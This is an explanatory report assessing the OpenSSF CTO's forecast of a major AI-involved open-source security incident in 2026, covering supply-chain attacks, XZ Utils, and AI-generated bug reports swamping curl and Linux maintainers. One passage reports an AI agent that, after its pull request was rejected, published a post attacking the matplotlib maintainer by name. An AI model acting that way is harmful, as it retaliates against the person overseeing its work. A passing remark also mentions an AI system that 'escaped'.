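# The OpenSSF CTO's prediction of a major AI-driven attack on open source in 2026

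## What is the OpenSSF, and how does open-source software reach its users?

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry body that works to make open-source software more secure. It belongs to the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind Linux and many other open-source projects. At the start of 2026, the OpenSSF's chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, predicted that a major AI-driven attack would hit open source that year, as Techzine reported in *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* (2026).

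Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy, change and build into their own products. In Intel's *From Fear to Confidence*, a 2024 podcast interview, Robinson said open source makes up 90 to 98% of most commercial software, depending on the study. An open-source project's maintainer decides what goes into it. Some maintainers are paid to do this by large companies, but many are volunteers who have no contract, and often no contact, with the businesses that depend on their work.

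The Linux Foundation launched the OpenSSF on 3 August 2020. Its announcement, *Technology and Enterprise Leaders Combine Efforts to Improve Open Source Security* (2020), named GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Red Hat among the founding board members. The OpenSSF absorbed several older efforts, including the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which began in 2014 in response to the Heartbleed bug, according to FOSS Force's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members as SLSA, Gemara, and AI Security Efforts Mature* (2026). Under the OpenSSF fee scale, premier members pay at least $250,000, other companies pay between $5,000 and $50,000 depending on their size, and universities, non-profits and government bodies join free. Robinson spoke in 2024 of "hundreds of members".

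Members cannot buy decisions about code. The governing board controls the budget and a technical council sets the overall strategy, but maintainers run the OpenSSF's own projects, and outsiders may take part without joining. The foundation has no authority over the millions of projects elsewhere. It offers them free training, guides, tools and a checklist of minimum security practices, the OSPS Baseline. According to the OpenSSF's FAQ, a project has to meet the Baseline only if a sponsoring organisation demands it, and projects can certify themselves. The foundation has the most influence indirectly, through the large public services that distribute open-source software. If those services adopt a protection, Robinson told Cybersecurity Dive, then "all projects within those ecosystems will inherit" it.

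Robinson, who goes by "CRob", has spent more than 25 years in engineering and security roles in finance, healthcare and manufacturing, including six in the product security team at the software company Red Hat, according to his OpenSSF biography. He is not a programmer by trade. He joined the OpenSSF's work in its second month as an ordinary participant and rose to chair its technical council. By August 2026 he was also chief security architect of the whole Linux Foundation, as he says in Sonatype's *Defending Open Source in the Age of AI*, and technology chief of Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June as a joint effort to fix and disclose vulnerabilities. He is well placed to hear about maintainers' problems, but he also works for organisations that raise money to deal with the danger he describes, which is a good reason to check his forecast against events.

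### From a pull request to a bank's servers

Suppose a contributor notices that a small library for converting dates between formats mishandles leap years. She copies the code, corrects a dozen lines and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the maintainer can accept or reject. The maintainer knows only her account name and the account's past activity. He reads the change, perhaps asks for a test, and accepts it.

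This process already relies on trust at two points. A maintainer who skims a change instead of checking every line is trusting the contributor. Everyone who later distributes or uses the code trusts the maintainer's judgement, and trusts that the maintainer, not someone with a stolen password, accepted the change.

Few users install a project's source code directly. An automated system called a build pipeline, often running on rented machines, tests the code, turns it into a package (an installable unit of software) and publishes it. Publishing requires a password or key, so pipelines tend to hold valuable secrets. The pipeline also downloads tools that strangers wrote, so the maintainer is trusting them as well as the company that runs the machines. Users trust that the finished package matches the public source code, and hardly any of them check.

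The package then goes to a registry, a public service from which people install packages. JavaScript programmers use npm, Python programmers PyPI, Java programmers Maven Central, and users of Microsoft's .NET use NuGet. Sonatype, the security company that maintains Maven Central, counted 9.8 trillion downloads from these four registries in 2025, about 8 trillion of them from npm (*2026 State of the Software Supply Chain*, 2026). That year npm also received more than 11 million new releases, or about 30,000 a day, too many for staff to read before publication. Registries run automated checks, but they generally accept a new version from anyone with the right key, which relies on only authorized people having that key.

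A different maintainer, who writes a calendar package, uses the date library instead of handling dates herself. She lists it as a dependency, meaning a package that hers needs in order to work. Usually she will accept a range of versions, such as anything from 2.0 up to 3.0, which means trusting releases that haven't been written yet.

Finally, a developer at a bank installs the calendar package. The installation tool reads the package's list of dependencies, fetches the date library, then fetches whatever the date library needs, and so on until nothing is missing. The bank is now running the contributor's dozen lines, though nobody there chose the date library and quite possibly nobody has heard of it. Programmers call a library installed this way a transitive dependency, and one application can have hundreds.

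The bank can help protect itself against a bad new release by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of every package so that nothing new arrives until someone has approved it. But pinning also keeps every old flaw in place, and Sonatype lists pinned versions among the main reasons companies keep downloading software with known vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerabilities and malicious packages

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can use. Reviewers miss it, and the software may work normally for years before someone finds the flaw and attacks the machines that run it. The maintainer fixes it by releasing a corrected version. Because publishing a flaw informs attackers as well as defenders, researchers usually tell the maintainer privately first. The OpenSSF's own policy allows at most 90 days before public disclosure. A vulnerability that has no fix yet is called a zero-day.

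A malicious package is one that somebody deliberately created or altered to do harm. It can cause harm as soon as a developer or a pipeline installs it, typically by copying passwords and keys, without anyone first having to find a flaw to exploit. Updating is a poor defence because the package may have arrived in an update. Victims have to remove it and replace every secret it could have read, and there is no reason to delay public disclosure for 90 days. Security specialists call it a supply-chain attack when harmful code arrives through software that the victim trusts and installs.

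Sonatype identified 454,648 malicious packages in 2025, according to ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI*. This figure doesn't measure damage well because it counts packages whether or not anyone installed them. Sonatype says a few self-copying campaigns on npm added 171,740 packages over several months.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and XZ Utils

Robinson compared his prediction to two accidents, Heartbleed and Log4Shell. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. Its developers released a fix on 7 April 2014, after users had been running the flawed code for two years. The flaw was in a feature that let a computer test whether a connection was still active by sending a short message, stating its length, and getting the same message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could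 send a very short message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That data might include passwords or the secret key that protected the whole site.

A doctoral student had contributed the code and one of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed it, but both overlooked the missing check. The survey firm Netcraft estimated that the flaw exposed about half a million websites, or about 17% of those with trusted encryption certificates. Thieves used it to take roughly 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time.

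Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java library Log4j, came to light in December 2021. Log4j records what a program does, such as who logged in or what a player typed into a chat. It could also look up information from addresses in the text it recorded, without good means of checking that text, as the policy researcher Trey Herr (2022) told a US Senate committee. An attacker who got a server to record a specially worded line could therefore make the server fetch and run the attacker's code. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Attackers made nearly a million attempts to exploit it in the first 72 hours, according to ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*.

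Finding every copy of Log4j was difficult. Herr testified that it often sat several layers deep in other software. Paganini (2021) reports in *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns* that Google found 35,863 packages on Maven Central that used vulnerable versions, 8% of the registry. GitHub recounts in *Inside the breach that broke the internet* that Christian Grobmeier, one of Log4j's maintainers, went to help his son with a problem in Minecraft and found a warning about his own library on the screen. The OpenSSF was then 16 months old, and its head had been in the post for about two months. The episode became a lasting reference point for the organization. A year later, in *Avoiding the Next Log4Shell*, Behlendorf (2022) was still urging open-source foundations to work together to prevent another such scramble.

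Log4j's maintainers published fixes that same month, yet the flawed versions are still in circulation. Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point* (2026), an article on Robinson's talk at KubeCon Europe, cites 619 million downloads in 2025 and 42 million vulnerable versions "still in use". Both figures come from Sonatype's report, and the article does not quote Robinson as saying either. Robinson discussed the report on the OpenSSF podcast he hosts, in *Big Thoughts, Open Sources Inaugural Episode*, with Sonatype's technology chief Brian Fox, who had joined the OpenSSF board.

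Sonatype found that in 2025 developers downloaded vulnerable versions of Log4j more than 42 million times, which was 13% of all Log4j downloads. This count doesn't directly measure use, because build pipelines fetch the same file again and again, and the three largest cloud providers account for 86% of all Maven Central downloads. Sonatype treats downloads as a sign of what build systems pull and warns against reading them as a number of users. The count can also understate use, because it leaves out a copy that a company installed in 2021 and never touched again.

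The 619 million figure is much less reliable. Sonatype says it counts 2025 downloads of Log4j packages that are affected by Log4Shell and have reached end of life, so they will get no more fixes. But if 42 million is 13% of all Log4j downloads in 2025, the total was about 320 million, and Sonatype's *Log4Shell Infographic* gives it as 299,643,258. The end-of-life packages cannot have twice as many downloads as Log4j as a whole. Sonatype may have counted a wider family of packages for the larger figure, but it does not explain its method. The 42 million is safer to use, but not as a share of the 619 million.

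In some countries, between 20 and 45% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions four years after the fix. Sonatype blames old build templates, pinned versions and transitive dependencies that no team feels responsible for.

In 2024, an attacker deliberately put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools in his spare time for years. The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, began sending in useful changes in 2021. In 2022, other accounts, apparently fake, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February and March 2024, released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet.

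Each step from contributor to user worked as it normally does. The harmful code was disguised among test files, and the instructions that activated it were in the release archive but missing from the public source code, where a reviewer would have looked. Linux distributions picked up the new releases because they came from a legitimate maintainer.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, such as Debian's testing branch and pre-release versions of Fedora, not the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The operation had taken more than two years under an invented identity. According to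 Techzine, Robinson regards it as a preview, since AI now makes contributors easy to invent.

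## What exactly did Robinson predict?

Robinson made the prediction in an interview that the technology news site TFiR published as *Why 2026 Will Bring AI-Orchestrated Breaches and a Global Compliance Wave*. He said he feared that 2026 would bring "some type of major Heartbleed- or Log4Shell-style incident that involves AI technologies". He cited the speed of AI tools and doubted that defenders could keep pace with something that "adjusts automatically".

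Robinson did not say who would be responsible, how many people would suffer or how likely the incident was. He did not mention open source in the prediction itself, although both of his examples were flaws in open-source libraries. He also spoke of an "incident", a broader term than "attack". Heartbleed, for example, was an emergency as soon as it became public, whether or not anyone was already exploiting it.

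The phrase "involves AI technologies" is broader still. It could cover attackers using a model to find a flaw or to run an entire attack, a coding assistant writing the flaw, or attackers breaking into an AI product. Robinson probably meant attackers' use of AI, because he had just said that the benefits companies get from it "also apply to the bad guys". His words about automatic adjustment suggest an attack that changes its methods as it runs, which is much more than a criminal using a chatbot to edit an email. But he was speaking off the cuff, and he may only have meant that AI tools adapt quickly.

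It is also unclear how confident he was, because "I fear that" can express either an expectation or just a worry. TFiR presented the remark as a forecast, the first of several in the interview. Another was that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for companies selling products containing software, would lead other countries to adopt similar rules.

### The prediction about human error

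In the same interview, Robinson predicted that human error would remain the leading cause of data breaches. He based this on annual breach reports from the telecoms company Verizon, in which, he said, the human factor is the most cited root cause every year. "It's not some sexy or exotic zero-day problem," he said. He blamed ignorance, lack of training, missing tools and simple mistakes.

Robinson's prediction of a spectacular AI incident is compatible with the prediction that human error will be the most common cause of breaches over the year. The AI prediction is about how bad one incident will be, and a single incident, however large, would hardly change the number of breaches attributed to each cause.

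Both predictions could be right about the same event. Suppose an AI agent tricks a maintainer into revealing the key to a popular package and uses it to publish a malicious version. The agent ran the attack, but an investigator could reasonably list human error as the root cause. Techzine's account of Robinson's views includes several such cases, including exhausted maintainers who accept malicious pull requests and developers who install whatever package a model suggests. Heartbleed also began with a simple oversight.

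The two predictions suggest different spending priorities for companies. If mistakes cause most breaches, training and routine checks will usually do more good than preparing for a new kind of AI attack. Robinson's advice to companies in the interview was quite ordinary. He told them to find out how software or a model was made, and who could change it, before adopting it.

The human-error prediction was also much safer to make. It extends a pattern that Robinson says has held every year, and he defines human error so broadly that few breaches fall outside it. For example, his definition would cover a company that failed to install a fix because it had no tool for tracking its software. The AI prediction had no such pattern behind it, since TFiR billed the coming breach as the first of its kind. So if Robinson is right about human error, that gives little reason to trust his AI prediction.

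### What he said at KubeCon, and when

According to Techzine, Robinson stood by his prediction at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe, a conference on open-source software for running applications in the cloud, though the big breach had not happened yet.

The conference took place in Amsterdam in late March 2026. The OpenSSF co-hosted a one-day security event alongside it on 23 March, which the Rust Foundation's *Open Source SecurityCon EU 2026* places at the same venue, the RAI. SiliconANGLE's *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026), which covers an interview Robinson gave at the conference, is dated 27 March. By 30 March the conference had ended and Efficiently Connected had published its *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026).

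Techzine published its article on Robinson's remarks between 26 and 29 May 2026, about two months after the event, so it is easy to place the remarks in May by mistake. The article is undated, but in Techzine's list of stories it falls between two that can be dated. The earlier story, about the Dutch government blocking a takeover by the American company Kyndryl, quotes the company as "extremely disappointed", a phrase from a statement that CRN's *Kyndryl-Solvinity Deal Block Signals Growing Acquisition Barriers For US IT Firms* dates to 26 May. The later story is *OpenSearch doubles downloads as open source alternative to Elasticsearch*, which the OpenSearch software project lists under 29 May. Such a delay wasn't unusual for Techzine, as the OpenSearch article also came out of a conversation at KubeCon.

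Because of the delay, it is unclear whether Techzine's statement that the big breach "hasn't happened yet" reflects Robinson's view in March or its own in late May. Only the later view could take an attack in April into account. If Robinson stood by the prediction in Amsterdam as something still to come, he did not think that any incident he knew of by then had fulfilled it.

Techzine does not quote Robinson directly. Open Source For You quotes him from the same conference, and one remark is close to the reason he had given TFiR: "The robots have infinite patience and velocity and time that we don't have." This shows that he still thought defenders would struggle to keep up, but it isn't a forecast of a particular event and has no date.

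In his interview with theCUBE, a video channel that belongs to SiliconANGLE's publisher, Robinson described a different fear. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages manufacturers to report flaws to the open-source projects whose code they use, and they face heavy penalties if they manage vulnerabilities badly. Robinson imagined a thousand companies using AI to fix the same flaw and sending a thousand slightly different versions to one maintainer. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel who was sitting next to him, replied that he would "love to have that problem". This could go wrong without an attacker, though Techzine points out that an attacker could hide a harmful change among the genuine fixes.

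### How the prediction became stronger

The prediction became stronger as others retold it. Robinson told TFiR about an incident that "involves" AI, but TFiR's headline said "AI-Orchestrated Breaches", which implies that AI would direct the attack. An incident can involve AI in much smaller ways. By late May, Techzine was describing a coming "AI-driven cyberattack on open source infrastructure", which made the incident definitely an attack and open source its target.

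The kind of event also changed, from accidents like Heartbleed and Log4Shell to attacks closer to the deliberate XZ Utils backdoor. Techzine mentions attackers who use AI to find zero-days, but it gives more space to stolen passwords, malicious packages and invented contributors.

Techzine's version is also far more certain. It wrote that Robinson was predicting "an inevitability", not a possibility, and in the next sentence that a major incident was "statistically likely before the end of 2026". Both phrases are Techzine's, and they conflict, because something likely may still not happen. "Statistically" is also hard to justify. Techzine lists reasons for worry, such as faster models, strong financial incentives for attackers and maintainers with few resources, but it gives no figure for how often major incidents happen or how much AI has raised the rate. Neither TFiR nor Techzine reports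 a probability from Robinson.

Robinson gave no probability, which makes his forecast harder to judge. A year without a disaster would disprove a forecast that one was inevitable by December, but wouldn't make a forecast of a 30% chance a bad one. Robinson's own words show at most that he thought such an incident likely enough to put it first in a list of predictions.

Robinson may have spoken more strongly in Amsterdam than he did to TFiR. Techzine's summary could therefore be accurate, but we can't check it without a quotation. This makes the TFiR quotation the best basis for judging the forecast, while Techzine's article is mainly evidence that he had not withdrawn it.

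Robinson sounded calmer in August, when he spoke to Sonatype shortly after the Black Hat security conference. He still talked of an "oncoming wave that's going to hit us all", and said that his new organisation, Akrites, would help to reduce the impact. But a wave of flaws, reports and attacks differs from a single incident on the scale of Log4Shell. He also compared the situation to a scare about eight years earlier, when researchers took up fuzzing, a way of finding flaws by feeding a program many random inputs. They sent maintainers reports of up to 700 pages, and people thought it was the end of the world, but "we got through it", he said.

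In the same conversation, he mentioned recent news that AI companies had suffered some "oopsies" and that "the robot escaped". He said the most plausible explanation was a failure to secure AI systems properly. He did not connect the news with his prediction.

### Four tests for the prediction

Robinson did not tell TFiR what would count as a correct prediction. The four tests in the table are an attempt to turn his wording into questions that can be checked against events, and do not come from him, Techzine or TFiR. Each test has a loose and a strict reading.

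| Test | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| What part did AI play? | Somebody used AI at some stage, or an AI product was the victim | A model chose and carried out most of the steps, and adapted as it went |
| Was open source the target or the route? | Open-source software featured somewhere in the incident | Harm reached many victims through open-source software they used |
| Was it on the scale of Log4Shell? | It put a similar number of systems at risk | Attackers also exploited it widely, and organisations in many industries had to respond |
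| Did it happen in 2026? | Some part of it took place that year | The harm occurred, and the public learned of it, by 31 December |

The loose reading of AI's role takes "involves" literally, so any use of AI counts. If a thief wrote a worm by hand and used a chatbot only to translate the email that tricked his first victim, the attack would pass the loose test and fail the strict one. Because criminals use AI for the same everyday jobs as everyone else, almost any large attack in 2026 might pass the loose test, including one that would have gone just as well without AI.

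The strict reading, based on Robinson's remark about automatic adjustment, may be too narrow. A gang might use a model to find in an afternoon a flaw that would have taken its own people months, then carry out the attack themselves. The attack would be AI-assisted rather than AI-run, but the gang could not have mounted it so quickly without AI. A useful test for such cases is whether the attack could have happened at the same speed and size without a model. This can be difficult to determine, because victims see what reached them but seldom how the attackers prepared it. Malicious code that looks machine-written suggests that a model wrote it, but not that a model chose the targets.

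The original prediction and Techzine's version differ most on the test about open source. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a package registry's servers, and the staff remove it before it can alter any packages. This would be an AI-driven attack on open-source infrastructure, as Techzine described, but it would not resemble Heartbleed or Log4Shell, which mattered because of the websites and companies that relied on the flawed code. Suppose instead that criminals use a model to find a flaw in a popular library and then rob thousands of businesses that run it. That fits what Robinson told TFiR very well, though nobody has attacked the library's maintainers or the registry that distributes it.

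On the strict reading, which follows the TFiR quotation, open source is the route to other victims. The loose reading excludes very little, because open source is so common in commercial software that some of it will be involved in nearly every computer break-in.

Scale is the hardest thing to measure. Robinson said "Heartbleed- or Log4Shell-style", so an incident as large as either would qualify, if "style" refers to size at all. Log4Shell is the better benchmark because researchers counted more of its effects, from affected packages to attempted attacks. Exposure and harm need separate counts because they can differ greatly. With Heartbleed, the theft from Canada's tax agency was tiny compared with the number of websites at risk. XZ Utils is a more extreme case, since Andres Freund found its backdoor early, but it might still count as large under a loose definition because of the machines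 it could have reached.

Malicious packages are especially hard to compare with Log4Shell. If a package had 100 million downloads a week and an attacker's version stayed online for three hours before the registry removed it, that version would be downloaded about 1.8 million times at an even rate. Many of those would be repeat downloads by build pipelines, and others would go to machines with nothing worth stealing. With Log4Shell, by contrast, attackers had years to look for unpatched systems. The damage from the malicious package would depend mostly on which passwords and keys it copied and what the thieves did with them, so a download count alone can't show that an incident was as big as Log4Shell.

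The date can be hard to check because supply-chain attacks can stay hidden for a long time. If somebody planted a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils in November 2026 and nobody noticed until 2028, Robinson would have been partly right. His prediction would still be wrong under the strict test at the end of 2026, since people can only judge a forecast on what they know at the time. The loose test is weak because an attack that did most of its damage in 2025 and merely continued into January 2026 would satisfy it.

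A single incident also has to pass all four tests. If an AI agent broke into one small company, and a gang working without AI spread a worm through half the packages on npm, neither attack would be the incident Robinson said he feared.

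## Why are maintainers overwhelmed?

Robinson's first reason for expecting a major incident was that maintainers already have more work than they can do. Techzine reports that they feel as if they are under a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through. AI tools have made bug reports and pull requests very easy to produce, but a person still has to check each one. Robinson worries that volunteers worn down by this work will accept a malicious change.

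The most detailed public figures come from curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), writes in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and printers.

### False reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty that paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities through the website HackerOne. In *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), Stenberg counted 477 reports up to October 2024. About 15% described vulnerabilities and 19% described ordinary bugs. The other 65% described neither, even before AI-written reports became common.

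Language models let people write a convincing vulnerability report without understanding the code. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one in which the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist and the evidence of a crash was made up. Such a report took the sender almost no effort and might earn a reward.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received in 2025, as of July, were "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for between half an hour and three hours each. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could use up all the time a volunteer had for the project that week.

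Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bug bounty. LWN, a Linux news site, says he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the programme would stop on 31 January.

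### When the reports became real

After briefly taking reports on GitHub, curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026. False reports had nearly disappeared, but the total number of reports was higher than ever. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. By October he had received hundreds more within a few months, and he said in *ignore the slop* (2026) that all of them involved AI to some extent.

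In November, curl received 45 findings in one email from OSS-Scanner, the AI company Anthropic's service for checking important open-source projects for flaws. The curl team had asked to join. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed five findings as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong.

| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
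|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 in total | 15% | 19% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | No figure |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | About 43% (2026 average before November) |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | 45 at once | 11% | 80% |

The share of genuine vulnerabilities is therefore no higher than it was before the surge in reports. There are now more reports, and a larger share of them describe ordinary bugs, which still need fixing. Anthropic's 11% also looks worse than it would have a year earlier, because curl has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

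Ending the bounty may have helped stop the false reports by removing the motive for sending them, but better tools are more likely to be the main cause, because other projects saw the same change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel maintainer who appeared with Robinson at KubeCon, noticed it at about the same time and said that security teams across open source were seeing it too. Stenberg also polled other maintainers on Mastodon, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and Django, said they had seen the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and people with the problem were more likely to answer.

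The workload kept growing for most of the year. In late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. For about a week in October, curl received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. The pace then eased, and his email of 21 November mentions eight new reports that week, none of them a vulnerability. Two weeks later Anthropic sent another 25 findings, all of low severity.

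The number of published vulnerabilities is a better measure of finished work. Each one gets a CVE, a number in a public catalogue of known flaws. In May, curl's developers guessed that they might publish 55 in 2026. They had already published 45 when Stenberg emailed on 18 September 2026, and his email of 16 October records another 24 with that month's release. A further 19 were waiting for the 9 December release, according to his email of 5 December. If all of them appear, the year's total will be about 88.

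TechSpot (2026) reports a similar jump in the Linux kernel, where a release now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs, compared with about 500 for several years before. The kernel team assigns CVE numbers to almost any fix that might affect security, so the total is a better measure of the amount of work than of the danger to users.

### Kroah-Hartman's "four in 30" and "they're real"

Kroah-Hartman has given two accounts of the bugs AI reports that seem hard to reconcile. According to Techzine, he said that a leading model had flagged 30 vulnerabilities, of which only four were legitimate. But he told Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, that the reports reaching open-source projects were now "good, and they're real".

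The figure of four in 30 describes one model's output. Techzine doesn't name the model or give the date. It says the other 26 were redundant, relied on outdated training data or introduced regressions, meaning they broke something that used to work. Only a change to the code can cause a regression, so the model had probably proposed fixes too, and some of those were bad. A "redundant" finding may be a real flaw that somebody had already reported, so the model did not necessarily invent all of the other 26.

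From about late February 2026, people were sending security teams reports described as "real". Some senders had presumably checked the model's findings and thrown out the worst. Before that, Kroah-Hartman had found the false reports rather funny. Posting as gregkh, he once estimated that about one arrived each week, which a team as large as the kernel's could easily handle.

He has given two other figures for unfiltered output, both better than four in 30. In the March interview, he said he had used a "really stupid prompt" to ask a model for problems in the kernel. It produced 60, each with a fix. Two-thirds of the fixes were right, though they needed tidying, and the rest were wrong but still pointed to a more or less real problem. In an August talk, he said that even the best models raise false alarms a quarter to a third of the time (Samuel, 2026, *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche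 de vulnérabilités*).

Four in 30 is about 13%, close to the share of curl's reports that identify real vulnerabilities. If by "legitimate" Kroah-Hartman meant a new, genuine vulnerability with a usable fix, the figure is unremarkable, and it would be a misleading estimate of how often models hallucinate in 2026.

### Why better reports take more work

Someone who knows the code can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but a report about a real function, with a working demonstration, takes much longer because somebody has to decide whether the behaviour is dangerous. In his October slides, Stenberg said that each issue takes "hours to days" and that higher-quality reports take longer. He also argues that ignoring a report of a real flaw because a machine found it would leave curl's users exposed.

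Many reports describe the same flaw. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that AI reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). People were finding the same things with the same tools, often on the same day, and the list's members spent their time forwarding messages or explaining that a fix already existed. Kroah-Hartman suspects that chatbots pass one user's discovery on to others. A reader of Samuel's article suggested instead that everyone is asking the same four or five models similar questions, which fits Torvalds's description and doesn't require the chatbots to share anything. Rudra (2026) reports in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that by late November the kernel's rules sent AI-found bugs through the ordinary public process, since keeping them secret only delayed the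 fix.

Duplicate reports can be slow to recognise when AI writes them, because two reports of the same flaw may each run to hundreds of lines and describe it differently. Stenberg complains that the reports repeat themselves and are equally long whether the problem is simple or complicated. He would prefer a short first paragraph written by a human.

Maintainers also have to deal with reports that exaggerate a bug's severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes models that try combinations of curl's options no real program would use until something unexpected happens, which the sender then calls a vulnerability. ISRG, the non-profit behind the free web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, also finds that AI reports in 2026 usually point to a real bug but often get its severity wrong. Curl can't just dismiss reports of minor bugs, because a reporter can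 appeal and another organisation may then issue the CVE.

After confirming a vulnerability, the team has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared, explain it in a public advisory and coordinate with the person who reported it. Curl also maintains three older versions for users who can't upgrade, so the team had to adapt 55 patches for the October release. Once the fixes are public, researchers feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes in nearby code, which leads to new reports. Some reports now include a patch, but Stenberg found that people usually had to write the fixes for Anthropic's findings themselves.

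Most of these flaws are minor. In May, Stenberg noted that every flaw found in curl over the previous few years was of low or medium severity. But in the autumn Anthropic reported one that the curl team rated high, the first with that rating since October 2023. The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it. Maintainers have to keep reading reports because a serious one can arrive on the same day as nine trivial ones.

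### What a hundred reports cost

An unstructured AI-generated report takes two to eight hours to process, according to Techzine's article on Robinson. Stenberg's figures for 2025 are similar, with three or four people each spending half an hour to three hours on a report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours.

A hundred reports at two to eight hours each take 200 to 800 hours, or 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. If four in every 30 are valid, the hundred include about 13 valid reports. Finding each valid one takes 15 to 60 hours, which is the hours per report divided by the share that are valid.

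| Share of reports that are valid | Hours of triage per valid report |
|---|---|
| 5% (curl, first half of 2025) | 40 to 160 |
| 11% (Anthropic's batch to curl) | 18 to 72 |
| 13% (four in 30) | 15 to 60 |
| 15% (curl, spring 2026) | 13 to 53 |
| 50% (imaginary) | 4 to 16 |

The result depends heavily on what counts as valid. Only five of Anthropic's 45 findings were vulnerabilities, but 41 pointed to a problem of some kind. If all 41 count, the time spent per useful finding would be only about two to nine hours.

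Maintainers' total workload can grow even as the time spent per valid report falls. Suppose a project gets 100 reports one year, of which 5% are valid, and 200 the next, of which 15% are valid. Checking each report takes five hours, and each valid one takes another ten for the fix, the advisory and the release. The project spends 500 hours on checking and 50 on fixing in the first year, then 1,000 on checking and 300 on fixing in the second. The time per valid report falls from 110 hours to about 43, but the total rises from 550 hours to 1,300. Curl has been in roughly this position since the spring, except that it also has many more ordinary bugs to fix.

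Producing a report costs far less than checking it. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in wages. Contrast sells security software, so it has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but half an hour is far less than Robinson's minimum. At two hours each, the same findings would keep one person busy for about three and a half years.

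### Pull requests and the attack on a matplotlib maintainer

AI has also increased the number of pull requests. The drawing tool Excalidraw received twice as many in the last quarter of 2025 as the quarter before, according to Nesbitt's *OSS Is Going Just Great*, a sarcastic timeline of AI's effects on open source. The maintainers of the programming language OCaml turned down an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines. Stenberg suspects that some of curl's new contributors don't understand the changes their agents have written, and so can't answer questions about them.

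In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent. The pull request offered a small speed improvement, a task the project had reserved for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of discrimination. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The anonymous person who had set up the agent later said he had not told it to write the attack, but his statement is the only evidence for this.

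The proposed code was not malicious, and nothing about the incident suggests a plan to exhaust maintainers, although Techzine uses the case to argue that this is the aim of such behaviour. Shambaugh did not give in, and the pull request stayed closed. But the case does show that rejecting a contribution can now harm a maintainer personally, even when no person is angry. An attacker could deliberately use the same method against a maintainer with less confidence or support.

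### The Cyber Resilience Act

Robinson expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to add to the pressure. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell products containing software in the EU have had to report any vulnerability in those products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, not to maintainers. Volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt.

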